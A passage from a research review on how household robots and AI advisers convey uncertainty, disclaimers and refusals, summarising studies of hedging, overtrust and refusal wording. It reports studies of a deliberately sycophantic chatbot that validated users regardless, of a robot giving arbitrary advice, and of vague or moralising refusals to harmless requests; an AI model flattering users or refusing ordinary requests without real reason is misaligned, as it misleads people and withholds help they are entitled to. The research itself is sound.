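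### "I'm not sure" against "it's not clear"

Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording works better, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. First-person hedges produced a significant change from plain answers and impersonal hedges did not, but a direct comparison of the two wordings found no significant difference in agreement or accuracy. They differed significantly only in willingness to use the tool, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones.

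Comparing hedged with unhedged answers inside each group even suggests the opposite. An impersonal hedge cut agreement with that particular answer from 85% to 71%, a significant drop. A first-person hedge cut it from 80% to 73%, which was not significant. The exploratory split shows where the drops fell:

| Wording | Followed a wrong answer, unhedged → hedged | Followed a right answer, unhedged → hedged |
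|---|---|---|
| First-person | 56% → 48% | down 3 to 4 points, to 89% |
| Impersonal | 67% → 52% | 95% → 83% |

The two sets of results are consistent with each other if first-person hedges made people warier of the tool as a whole. The first-person group followed only 56% of the wrong answers that carried no hedge, compared with 67% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw plain answers. Participants' written explanations of why the tool expressed uncertainty support this. In the first-person group, 21% blamed the limits of the system, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group, which was told "it's not clear", more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question, and neither is a reason to doubt the tool's next answer.

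These figures can replace the invented ones in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. If a robot hedged every answer and people reacted as they did to individual hedged answers here, first-person hedges would break even at a harm ratio of roughly 3 to 4 and impersonal hedges at roughly 7, compared with 9 for the blanket caution in that example.

A household robot differs from this tool in important ways. Participants had a browser in front of them, took about two minutes over each question, and were answering for pay rather than deciding what to do about their own symptoms. The hedges appeared on half of all answers, in a single session, and Kim and colleagues warn that people may respond differently to a system they use repeatedly.

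### Percentages, diagrams and shaded words

A spoken or written hedge covers a whole answer, but a single answer often contains several claims, some more reliable than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show which parts of an answer are uncertain. They recruited 192 people in the United States through Prolific, another site for paid participants, and required a degree and some experience with language models. The task closely followed Kim and colleagues, with eight hard medical questions from the same collection and wrong answers to half of them. The answers were written by gpt-4o-mini, and participants could click on links or use a search panel beside them.

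One group of 48 saw the answers alone. A second saw a bar with one percentage, supplied by the model, for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that divided the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with words shaded red, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability.

| What people saw | Gave the model's answer when it was wrong | Gave the model's answer when it was right | Overall accuracy |
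|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.7% | 82.7% | 65.7% |
| One percentage | 55.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |
| Diagram with percentages | 51.9% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 57.3% | 88.6% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column were not significant. Shaded words, which were meant to make people more careful, raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, about equally for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues also report a slightly different set of agreement figures, in which shading again raises agreement with both kinds of answer.

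One possible reason is that shading a few words makes the rest seem approved. Another is that a word's probability reflects phrasing as much as truth, so the darkest words may not be the doubtful facts. Participants were divided about this display, and some used it to decide what to check.

The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the model, but it led them to check less before deciding. They clicked on a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw only answers, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the model more, yet were less confident in their own final answers than people who saw no percentages. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability from the display.

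The hedge suggested at the start of the report, in which the robot says it is confident about rinsing the eye but unsure for how long, also divides an answer into parts. The experiment gives some reason to expect that such a careful-sounding breakdown will reassure people, who then won't read the label. It doesn't settle this, because the diagram added arguments as well as percentages, so either could have reduced checking, and because a robot can speak only a sentence or two, while the screen showed a whole map.

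People with the diagram checked much less but were no less accurate. If checking alone explained why hedges helped in the earlier experiment, their accuracy should have dropped. Perhaps the questions were so hard that looking things up did little good. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the answers right.

### The same words from a different speaker

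Zhou and colleagues showed that the effect of a hedge depends on who says it and on the subject. In their Rel-A.I. experiments, participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question, such as the capital of Estonia, and only the opening of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look up the answer themselves later. Relying won points if the hidden answer was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored nothing. Each of the three experiments had 50 participants, and the phrases were those that nine widely used language models produce most often.

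In one experiment, people played with two agents on the same 30 geography questions. One agent mixed strong phrases ("I'm certain it's…") with moderate ones ("I'm pretty sure it's…"). The other mixed the same moderate phrases with weak ones ("It could be…"). People relied on the strong phrases 95% of the time and the weak ones 10%. They relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the confident agent used them and 57% when the hesitant agent did. The gap was larger for some phrases, reaching 20% for "I'm pretty sure it's".

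A household robot's manufacturer cannot decide what a phrase will mean to people without considering how the robot usually talks. "I think that's safe" comes across as a warning from a robot that usually sounds certain, but as comparatively good news from one that hedges most of what it says. People also rated the hesitant agent lower for competence (2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the confident one), and fewer were willing to work with it again (40%, against 74%).

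Reliance also varied by subject. People relied on moderately confident answers 59% of the time in college mathematics and 60% in abstract algebra, but only 50% to 53% of the time in philosophy, religion and law. They relied on weakly confident answers 12% to 15% of the time in the mathematical subjects and 6% to 7% in the others. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people still think of computers as good at math. If so, people may give too little weight to a robot's hedge on safety questions that involve a number, such as how far to dilute a cleaner or how many minutes to rinse.

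A friendly greeting before the hedge had a smaller effect. Across five greetings, reliance rose by an average of 1.7%. "I'm happy to help!" raised it by 2.9%, while "I'm here to help" made no detectable difference. The paper's summary reports 30% more reliance on agents that seem more competent, but that figure compares groups of participants whom the researchers sorted by how their impressions changed. It shows that impressions and reliance are correlated, but not that a greeting raises reliance by that much.

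None of this shows whether people can tell right advice from wrong, because participants never saw an answer to judge. The game measures how much weight people give a phrase. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm from friendliness. In that study, 199 people answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time and was either warm or neutral in style. They could consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded which ones they visited. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more than the neutral one. A friendly voice, which most makers of home robots will want, may therefore weaken a hedge.

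Yazan and colleagues also found that whether people checked an answer depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer's properties. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. If that carries over to robots, hedges would mostly influence people between these extremes. Consulting another AI system predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not.

In real conversations with chatbots, users question answers only slightly more often when the answers contain hedging. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzes records of such conversations, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim. A language model sorted the replies into accepting the claim, checking it ("Are you sure?") and challenging it. Users accepted about 71% of the time. After answers that contained hedging, the ratio of checking to accepting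 was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was about 4% higher. Chatbots probably hedge more on hard questions, so the hedging may not have caused even these small differences. Users may also have checked elsewhere without mentioning it, and the records do not show which answers were right.

Biswas and Lin's definition of checking points to a problem that would be worse with a talking robot. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim. Chatbots in these records referred to research, experts or reports in 32% of their answers, but gave a web address in just over 1%. A talking robot has no links to click, so its hedge leads to a useful check only if the listener has another source at hand, such as a label, a manual or another person.

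### Doubt shown by movement

Robots can show uncertainty without speaking, and people recognise some of these signals easily. Bector and colleagues designed movements for a robot arm approaching an object and showed animations of them to 55 people. The confident arm moved straight in with a single pause. The hesitant arm accelerated half as fast, paused five times and drew back three times by five centimetres. A third version looked from side to side as it approached, to suggest curiosity, and a fourth jerked back and trembled, to suggest fear.

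Participants chose from six labels. The intended one was always the most common choice:

| Intended state | Chose the intended label (of 55) | Most common mistake reported |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 47 | |
| Curious | 29 | Hesitant (13) |
| Hesitant | 34 | Fearful (14) |
| Fearful | 38 | |

Participants saw all four animations together, so some may have matched the last one by elimination. Before they saw the labels, they most often described the hesitant arm as "confused". In paired comparisons, more retreats, longer pauses and a slower approach made the arm look more hesitant. When the arm retreated five times instead of once, 54 of the 55 participants judged it more hesitant.

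The study measured whether people recognized hesitation, not whether it changed how much they relied on the robot. People can see that an arm is hesitating and still drink what it hands them. Confusing hesitation with fear also matters, because a robot that seems afraid of a bottle implies danger, while a hesitant one implies only that it is unsure. In an earlier study that Bector and colleagues cite, observers associated hesitant arm movements with lower competence and a lower chance of success. That suggests movement can lower people's expectations, but it doesn't show whether they are lowered when the robot is likely to fail.

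*Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues, 2016) provides the strongest evidence on that point. In two experiments, participants learned either that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance or that they did not. People rated the robot with predictive gestures as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable. Those who had learned the connection also acted immediately after the gesture to prevent a failure, which limited the damage from the robot's mistakes.

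These participants intervened when the robot signalled that they should, instead of simply trusting it less across the board. They also thought better of the robot for giving the signal. By contrast, the first-person hedges in the medical search tool made people less willing to use it. One explanation is that people resent expressions of doubt that don't help them but appreciate warnings that turn out to be justified.

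The experiments tested robots performing tasks themselves, and advice is a harder case. Someone watching a robot carry a tray can see whether it drops the tray after the warning gesture, and can learn what the gesture means after a few repetitions. Someone who follows a robot's doubtful advice about a ladder usually cannot learn this way, because a ladder that holds today may still be unsafe. They may also have no obvious way to prevent harm except to ignore the advice.

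The animations and screen experiments do not reproduce the influence of a robot's physical presence. Bector and colleagues cite research in which physically present robots were more persuasive than robots on a screen. They also describe a study by Schömbs and others of robot-assisted decisions, in which people's judgments depended on both how the display presented uncertainty and the display's embodiment. A physically present robot that says it is unsure would therefore have to overcome a stronger pull towards compliance, like the one in the smoke-filled corridor. Its presence might also make its expression of uncertainty more persuasive, and these results do not show which effect is larger.

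### Hedges that track errors

Most of these tests arguably put hedging at a disadvantage. Kim and colleagues attached hedges at random, and Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's own estimates without selecting them for quality. A robot that hedged mainly on its wrong answers should do better. Van den Brule and colleagues' experiments support this, since the useful gestures were those that predicted failure. Kim and colleagues also cite a study by Radensky and others, who tested a music recommendation system with different levels of calibration. Accurate confidence signals raised trust most without encouraging overreliance, though some underreliance could remain.

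The figures from the medical search tool give a rough idea of what would happen if a robot matched its hedges perfectly to its errors. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges in the first person on exactly those 100. If people react as they did to the random hedges, they would follow about 48 of the wrong answers, compared with 67 if the robot never hedged. They would still accept more than nine in ten of the right answers, which carry no hedge.

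People might respond more strongly to a robot's hedges once they learned that its hedged answers are probably wrong. They could not learn this in the search experiment, because the hedges were random and there were only eight questions. The gesture experiments suggest that people do learn when a signal is reliable. But to learn, people need to see whether the robot was right, and with safety advice at home they rarely do. Early experience may also have lasting effects. Zhou and colleagues cite two studies in which people who first used an overconfident system kept relying on it wrongly even after it became calibrated. A software update that corrected a robot's confidence estimates would therefore not immediately change how a household relied on it.

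Another worry is that selective hedges make people trust unhedged answers too much. If a robot speaks up when it is in doubt, people may take an unhedged answer as certain, but the confident falsehoods described in the previous section carry no hedge. The search experiment is modestly reassuring. Participants who saw impersonal hedges on other answers followed 67% of the unhedged wrong answers, the same share as participants who never saw a hedge. However, hedges in that experiment did not indicate which answers were wrong, so participants had little reason to trust an answer more because it lacked one. If a robot's hedges were usually right, people would have good reason to do so, and they would be less likely to question an unhedged error.

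The effect of a robot's hedge also depends largely on whether the person can act on the doubt. Someone wondering about a ladder or a cleaning product has time to read a label or ask a neighbour, so a hedge that prompts them to do so does little harm. But a person with drain cleaner in one eye has no time to search, and hedging the instruction to rinse can only weaken it.

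## Telling people in advance that the robot can be wrong

A robot can also warn people before it gives any advice, for instance by saying on its first day that it makes mistakes. Unlike a hedge, this limitation disclosure describes the robot as a whole and stays the same for every question. This appeals to manufacturers because a robot that cannot tell which of its answers are wrong can still truthfully say that some are.

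Suppose a robot tells someone in March that it can be wrong, and in June it wrongly tells them that they can pour limescale remover into a toilet that contains bleach. The disclosure prevents the injury only if the person noticed it in March, took it as a reason to check, remembers it in June and then reads the label instead of pouring. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) describes a similar sequence from research on warnings, in which people notice a warning, understand it and respond to it. When a robot speaks its warning, people also have to remember it, because there is nothing left to look at. If 80% of people managed each of the four steps, only 41% would manage all of them.

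Most experiments make the first three steps easy by giving the warning minutes before the decision or showing it on the screen beside the answer. They therefore mainly test whether people act on the warning.

### A humanoid that called itself fallible

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), a robot admitted that it could be wrong and then gave worthless advice. Participants played drone operators who had to tell enemy fighters from civilians. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. Participants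 chose which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, and the robot agreed or disagreed. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile.

Before the first round, the robot told participants that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and that the decisions were up to them. According to UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), participants heard that the robots had limited capabilities and could give wrong advice. Nobody told them that the robot was not analysing the photographs. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, whether or not they were right.

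Experiment 1 took place in a laboratory with 135 students. About half sat two metres from a life-sized humanoid robot, and the others saw the same robot projected at the same height. Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 adults.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
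| Went against their first identification on whether to fire, when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants would have kept their original accuracy if they had ignored the robot throughout. Disagreement with the robot lowered participants' accuracy by about 18 points in Experiment 1 and 24 in Experiment 2, where their revised answers were worse than guessing.

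Every participant heard the robot call itself fallible, and most still deferred to it. Because the experiments had no comparison group that never heard the disclosure, they can't show whether it had any effect. Without it, people might have switched 58% or 80% of the time.

People were less likely to switch when their first answer was right. In Experiment 1, those who kept their answer had started out more confident (66 out of 100) than those who switched (49). People were also less likely to switch after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often.

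Experiment 1 found no detectable difference between the physically present robot and a projection of it. This tests presence more directly than the evacuation studies do, but the projection was as tall as the real robot and spoke and moved in the same way. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that this human-like manner may have hidden any effect of physical presence. Experiment 2 compared the animated humanoid with two box-like machines. One spoke the same lines as the humanoid, and the other gave the spoken introduction and then showed its verdicts in a text box. Participants switched in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking box and 65.1% with the box that used text. Only the talking robots argued their case, with lines such as "Thank you for changing your mind", so the small gap suggests that social pressure after the disclosure was not the main reason people disregarded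 the disclosure.

### How fallible is "fallible"?

Someone can understand that a robot makes mistakes and still be right to follow it. Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time. The choice has only two options, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the robot is right and the participant wrong is 0.85 × 0.28, or about 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.72 × 0.15, or about 0.11. Given what the participant believes, the robot would be right in 69% of disagreements, so the participant should switch to its answer.

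The participants misjudged the robot's accuracy, and the disclosure did not help them correct this. In Experiment 2, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. "I can be wrong" is true both of a robot that errs once in a thousand answers and of one that guesses, so it gives listeners who already think the robot is the better judge no reason to change their minds.

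Experience might teach people how often the advice is wrong, but only if they find out how it turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered difficult questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. Some chatbots always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. Reliance started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

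Holbrook's participants also never learned whether their answers were correct, and they couldn't check because the photographs were gone. The hedges in the medical search experiment seem to have worked by prompting people to look things up. A disclosure may therefore help someone at home who can read the label on a bottle more than it helped Holbrook's participants, whose only alternative was a blurred memory.

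### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) studied a situation more relevant to home life, in which a robot's record disagrees with what the user remembers. The 176 online participants watched a video, filmed from the user's point of view, of a robot that manages a family's health. The user comes home from a mindfulness class, and the robot says that it is 4 PM and time for their medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 PM. Participants then said what they would do in the user's place and why they thought the two times differed.

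Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) took the robot's and 53 kept to the remembered one. The researchers had the robot either repeat its information or give an explanation backed by system records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's sharing account. They also varied how sociable the robot was, for example whether it greeted the user and recalled earlier conversations. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on the choice or on how much people trusted the robot.

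The explanation did change what people blamed. Without it, 50% thought that the user had made a mistake, such as misremembering the time, and fewer than 5% thought that somebody else had altered the robot's information. With it, those shares were 22% and 35%. The choices people made differed sharply with the cause they suspected:

| Most likely cause, in the participant's view | People | Followed the robot |
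|---|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A clock change or time zone | 16 | 63% |
| A fault in the robot or its settings | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else changed the information | 35 | 34% |

The explanation moved people towards causes that went with less compliance, so it should have lowered compliance somewhat, and it may have. Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot that explained itself and 73% followed the one that did not. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take nearly 300 people in each group, and this experiment had 83, so its finding of no significant effect does not rule out a modest one.

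Wang and colleagues interpret the results as overtrust. The 16 people who blamed the robot and followed it anyway are the strongest support for that. The case is less clear for the others, because the video does not show which time was correct, and a written schedule is often a better guide than memory. The experiment also tested an explanation of where the robot's information came from, rather than an admission that the information could be wrong. Participants also watched a stranger's dilemma on a screen and did not have to take a pill themselves.

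### Disclaimers beside the answer

Controlled comparisons of a disclaimer with no disclaimer come from studies of on-screen text. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports one with 400 people in the United States. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. After a first attempt, they saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. A correct final answer earned a small bonus.

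One group saw the advice alone. Another saw the same advice followed by a fixed sentence reminding them to verify it because the model might not know their full situation. A third group saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out.

The logic questions produced these results, for cases in which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

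| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 means people follow right and wrong advice equally often. Only the disclaimer had a statistically significantly better ratio than plain advice, and it was also the only change that did not reduce the use of right advice. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, such a disclaimer would have no drawback to weigh against its benefit. Highlighting, if it had the effects in the table, would do more good than harm only when following a wrong answer is more than seven times as harmful as ignoring a right one.

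The disclaimer group was also the only one to gain less confidence after following wrong advice than after following right advice. Its members spent hardly any more time on the answers than people who saw no disclaimer.

The finding that a one-sentence disclaimer outperforms more elaborate designs is fragile. It rests on two logic questions. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio between an altered version and plain advice 12 times, three times for the logic task and nine for the jars, and only the disclaimer on the logic task passed the usual 5% threshold. One false positive among 12 comparisons would not be surprising. On the jars, the disclaimer made no significant difference to the ratio. When only almost complete adoption counted as following advice, the disclaimer reduced how often people followed bad advice from 32% to 21%. The rate for good advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, but that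 drop was not significant. If one answer in ten is wrong, those drops would break even at a harm ratio of about 6.5.

The sentence also appeared with every answer, so nobody had to remember it, and it told people to do something. A robot's introductory speech would not have these advantages. Participants had also already committed to an answer of their own, which Bo and colleagues note can itself make people more careful. But most of Holbrook's participants switched even after committing to an answer. A robot could repeat a reminder after each piece of advice, but people might stop paying attention to it.

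Shorter, vaguer warnings have been less effective. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on how people respond to AI errors and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They describe a randomized trial by Kıyak and others in which medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took as much diagnostic advice as those who saw no notice. In another study they review, by Spearing and others, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the effect of particular false claims it had generated.

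### Lower trust, same influence

The same split appears in a much larger experiment on a different failing, sycophancy. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. The analysis covered 2,610 people, who saw either no label or one of three banners above the chat. One banner only identified the chatbot as an AI. Another added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

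The plain AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two explicit banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, rate it as slightly less objective and feel slightly less inclined to use it again, with shifts of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. But people who saw the banners were about as convinced that they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who saw none. Given the margins of error, the banners could still have changed people's belief that they were right by up to a fifth of a standard deviation.

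Ibrahim and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the banners did not change what people took from the conversation. A label addresses deliberate judgment, while flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the banners did not change that feeling. People may also accept that a warning applies to users in general but not to themselves. Flattery about a quarrel is quite different from advice about a ladder, and the chatbot was influencing people's view of themselves, which they may guard more closely than their view of a cleaning product. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether notices about mistakes are similarly limited, but do not test this.

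### Can a disclaimer make a robot more convincing?

A speaker who volunteers a weakness can seem honest, so a disclaimer might raise trust in everything else the speaker says. Todkar reports signs of this among 52 people who rated short passages on finance, medicine and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. In written comments, some participants took the disclaimers on the AI passages as evidence of honesty or self-awareness, and one wrote that the disclaimer increased their confidence.

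The evidence is thin because it comes from an exploratory study by a secondary-school student, and only the comments support the honesty effect. The position of the disclaimer did not significantly affect how much people thought it had influenced them. That measure also looks unreliable, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.23 to 3.40 among people who saw one.

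Ibrahim and colleagues' results count against a general honesty effect, since their plain label did not raise trust and the explicit ones lowered it. But a robot has more ways to seem candid than a banner does. Holbrook and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people found a robot that reacted to its own obvious mistake with human-like expressions more trustworthy than one that made no mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite research suggesting that labels can make people rely on a system more by giving them a false sense of understanding how it works. It remains open whether a spoken admission at the start of a robot's service also increases reliance, but if it does, the most charming version of the disclosure would be the worst choice.

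### Language models have mostly stopped adding disclaimers

A robot maker that wants a disclaimer will probably have to write its own, since language models rarely supply one. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions drawn from common internet searches, asking each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

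| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (one model) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Among the 2024 models, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash added a disclaimer to 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to only 2.5%. Of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 added none. The other two added a few, but never to answers about emergencies or drug safety, the two categories closest to what someone would urgently ask a robot. Disclaimers were already uncommon in those categories in 2022, when that year's model added them to 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on drug safety.

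Newer models have replaced the ones that Sharma and colleagues tested in early 2025, so the current rate may differ. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, which may have remained common and arguably helps more because it tells people what to do. They also queried the models directly, without the notices that an app might add on its own screen.

Sharma and colleagues call the decline a safety concern and recommend making disclaimers mandatory in every medical answer. The experiments above do not support that remedy very well. A disclaimer on every answer is the blanket caution described at the start of the report, which does worse as the advice improves. In their tests on medical images, the more accurate models did tend to add fewer disclaimers. Their recommendation to vary disclaimers with the severity of the case is more promising because it concentrates the caution where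 a mistake would do most harm.

### "I cannot smell gas"

Suppose someone notices an odd smell in the kitchen and asks the robot whether it is safe to light the stove. The robot's camera shows nothing unusual, and it says yes. If it has only mentioned earlier that it can make mistakes, the person has no more reason to doubt this answer than any other. If it says "I cannot smell gas", the person knows why to discount this answer and that their own nose is better evidence. Holbrook's participants thought the robot was better at the task than they were, and a general admission that it could be wrong did not remove that belief. A specific disclosure contradicts the belief for one kind of question.

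A specific disclosure also breaks even at a lower level of harm than a general one. Suppose 20 of the robot's 1,000 answers concern whether the air in a room is safe, and 10 of those are wrong. If a warning lowers following equally for all 20, it breaks even when following a wrong answer does as much harm as ignoring a right one. A warning on everything breaks even only when following a wrong answer does nine times as much harm. The robot can also give the specific warning without calibrated confidence, because a missing sensor is a fixed fact that the manufacturer knows, and it causes the errors that confidence estimates fail to detect.

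The best support for specific disclosure comes from a study by Cabrera and others, described by Blanchard and colleagues. People working with an AI system on tasks in three domains saw short descriptions of where it tended to fail, which improved both their detection of its errors and their appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but the evidence for it limited. Ibrahim and colleagues' results point the other way. Their explicit banners described a specific failing but did not reduce its influence. The difference may be that a person warned about gas can open a window and leave, while a person warned about flattery has only their own judgment to fall back on, which the flattery has distorted.

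No robot in the experiments described so far named a particular sense or skill that it lacked. The closest case is the Georgia Tech variant in which an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and some followed it anyway. A proper test would compare a robot that discloses nothing, one that says it can be wrong, and one that names a sense or skill it lacks. It would ask people about matters that depend on the missing ability and matters that don't, because people may assume that a robot that names one weakness is reliable at everything else.

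A household robot has dozens of such gaps, and nobody will remember a list of them from the first day. The robot could instead mention each gap when its subject comes up, but its software would then have to recognise, for example, that a question about an odd smell is a question about gas. The warning could still mislead, because carbon monoxide has no smell, and a person who hears only that the robot cannot smell gas may sniff the air, notice nothing and light the stove. The robot also has to say that people cannot smell carbon monoxide either, and that only a carbon monoxide alarm can detect it.

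## Declining to give high-stakes instructions

A robot that cannot smell gas can say so and leave the decision about the stove to the person. It can also decline to answer. Declining matters most when a wrong answer could injure someone, such as when a person asks how much medicine to give a feverish child or which wire goes to which terminal behind a light switch.

Most research on refusal doesn't address requests for high-stakes instructions. Robot researchers have mainly studied commands, such as an order to knock something over. Refusing a command usually prevents the action, because the robot would have carried it out. Language model researchers have mainly studied misuse, where someone may want help harming others. A parent who asks a robot how much medicine to give a child isn't trying to hurt anyone and will give the dose themselves, so they can still guess the amount if the robot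 declines to answer.

### Four reasons and how to word them

*Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five things a robot should check before it accepts an instruction: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now, whether its role obliges it to, and whether the task would break a moral or social norm. Requests for advice need a similar check. Suppose a parent holds up a bottle of paracetamol syrup and asks how much to give a two-year-old. The robot might decline for any of four reasons.

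| Reason | Wording that fits | What the parent can do next |
|---|---|---|
| It does not know | "I don't know the dose for this brand. The leaflet in the box gives it." | Read the leaflet |
| It cannot see enough | "I can't read the strength on that bottle. Can you turn the label to the light?" | Supply the missing fact and ask again |
| It lacks authority | "My maker doesn't let me give doses for children. A pharmacist can." | Ask a pharmacist |
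| It judges the stakes too high | "I'm only fairly sure, and too much could damage her liver. Please check with a pharmacist first." | Wait, knowing why |

Giving the wrong reason for a refusal can mislead. If the robot calls the question too dangerous when it can't read the label, the parent may withhold a medicine that would have been fine. "I can't help with that" is worse, because it fits all four rows. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, point out that people who refuse a request may be unable or unwilling, but that distinction is less clear for a robot whose program rules something out. *Broadening the Scope of Noncompliance*, from the language-model research institute Ai2, also separates requests that call for a direct refusal from those that call for an admission of inability or just a disclaimer.

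Current language models rarely give the first two reasons in the table. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and had another model classify the replies. Of the refusals, 70% gave a moral or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's own rules and 1% cited a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave moral or legal reasons in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.

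Disapproval was often apt for those prompts because they asked for harmful things, but it would be badly out of place with the parent. Around 40% of the models' refusals about suicide and self-harm also presented the request as wrong, even though disapproval could hurt the person asking. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by having the robot's software, not the language model, supply the reason for a refusal. The software already registers whether an unreadable label, a forbidden topic or a low confidence score triggered the refusal, and it can pass that reason to the speech system. In 2021, Briggs and colleagues went further and warned against relying purely on neural text generation in any interaction between people and robots, although they had models of GPT-3's generation in mind.

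### From a flat "no" to a question

A robot that declines to give a full answer can still say several things. Suppose someone has taken the cover off a dead light switch, found a loose wire and asked the robot which terminal it goes to.

- A flat refusal: "I can't help with that."
- A refusal with a reason: "I can't tell from here which wire is live, and a wrong guess could start a fire."
- A refusal with a pointer to help: the same, followed by "An electrician can sort this out."
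- A partial answer limited to safe steps: "Switch that circuit off at the breaker and leave it off. Don't reconnect anything."
- A clarifying question first: "Is the switch warm, or can you see any scorching?"

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of how people rate a language model's refusals, one on technical limits and one on policy restrictions. The studies compared a brief refusal that gave no reason with factual, opinionated and diverting refusals. People found the brief refusal significantly more frustrating and significantly less useful, appropriate and relevant than the other styles. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

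Partial answers did well in a larger comparison. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people evaluate 3,840 pairs of questions and replies. The replies used direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance or full compliance. The type of reply largely determined how people felt about the exchange, and the motive behind the question made a negligible difference. The researchers recommend partial compliance, which means giving general information without the details needed to act on it.

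Both studies measured people's impressions of text. *When Robots Say No* (2025) sets up a similar comparison for physical tasks, in which a supervisor tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot either lifts it, refuses and expresses concern about the harm, or refuses and offers to fetch a dolly. The rating form covers perceived safety and blame as well as trust, which suits the household case better than frustration alone. These ratings still don't measure what people do after a refusal, since a person can find it pleasant and helpful and then go back to the loose wire.

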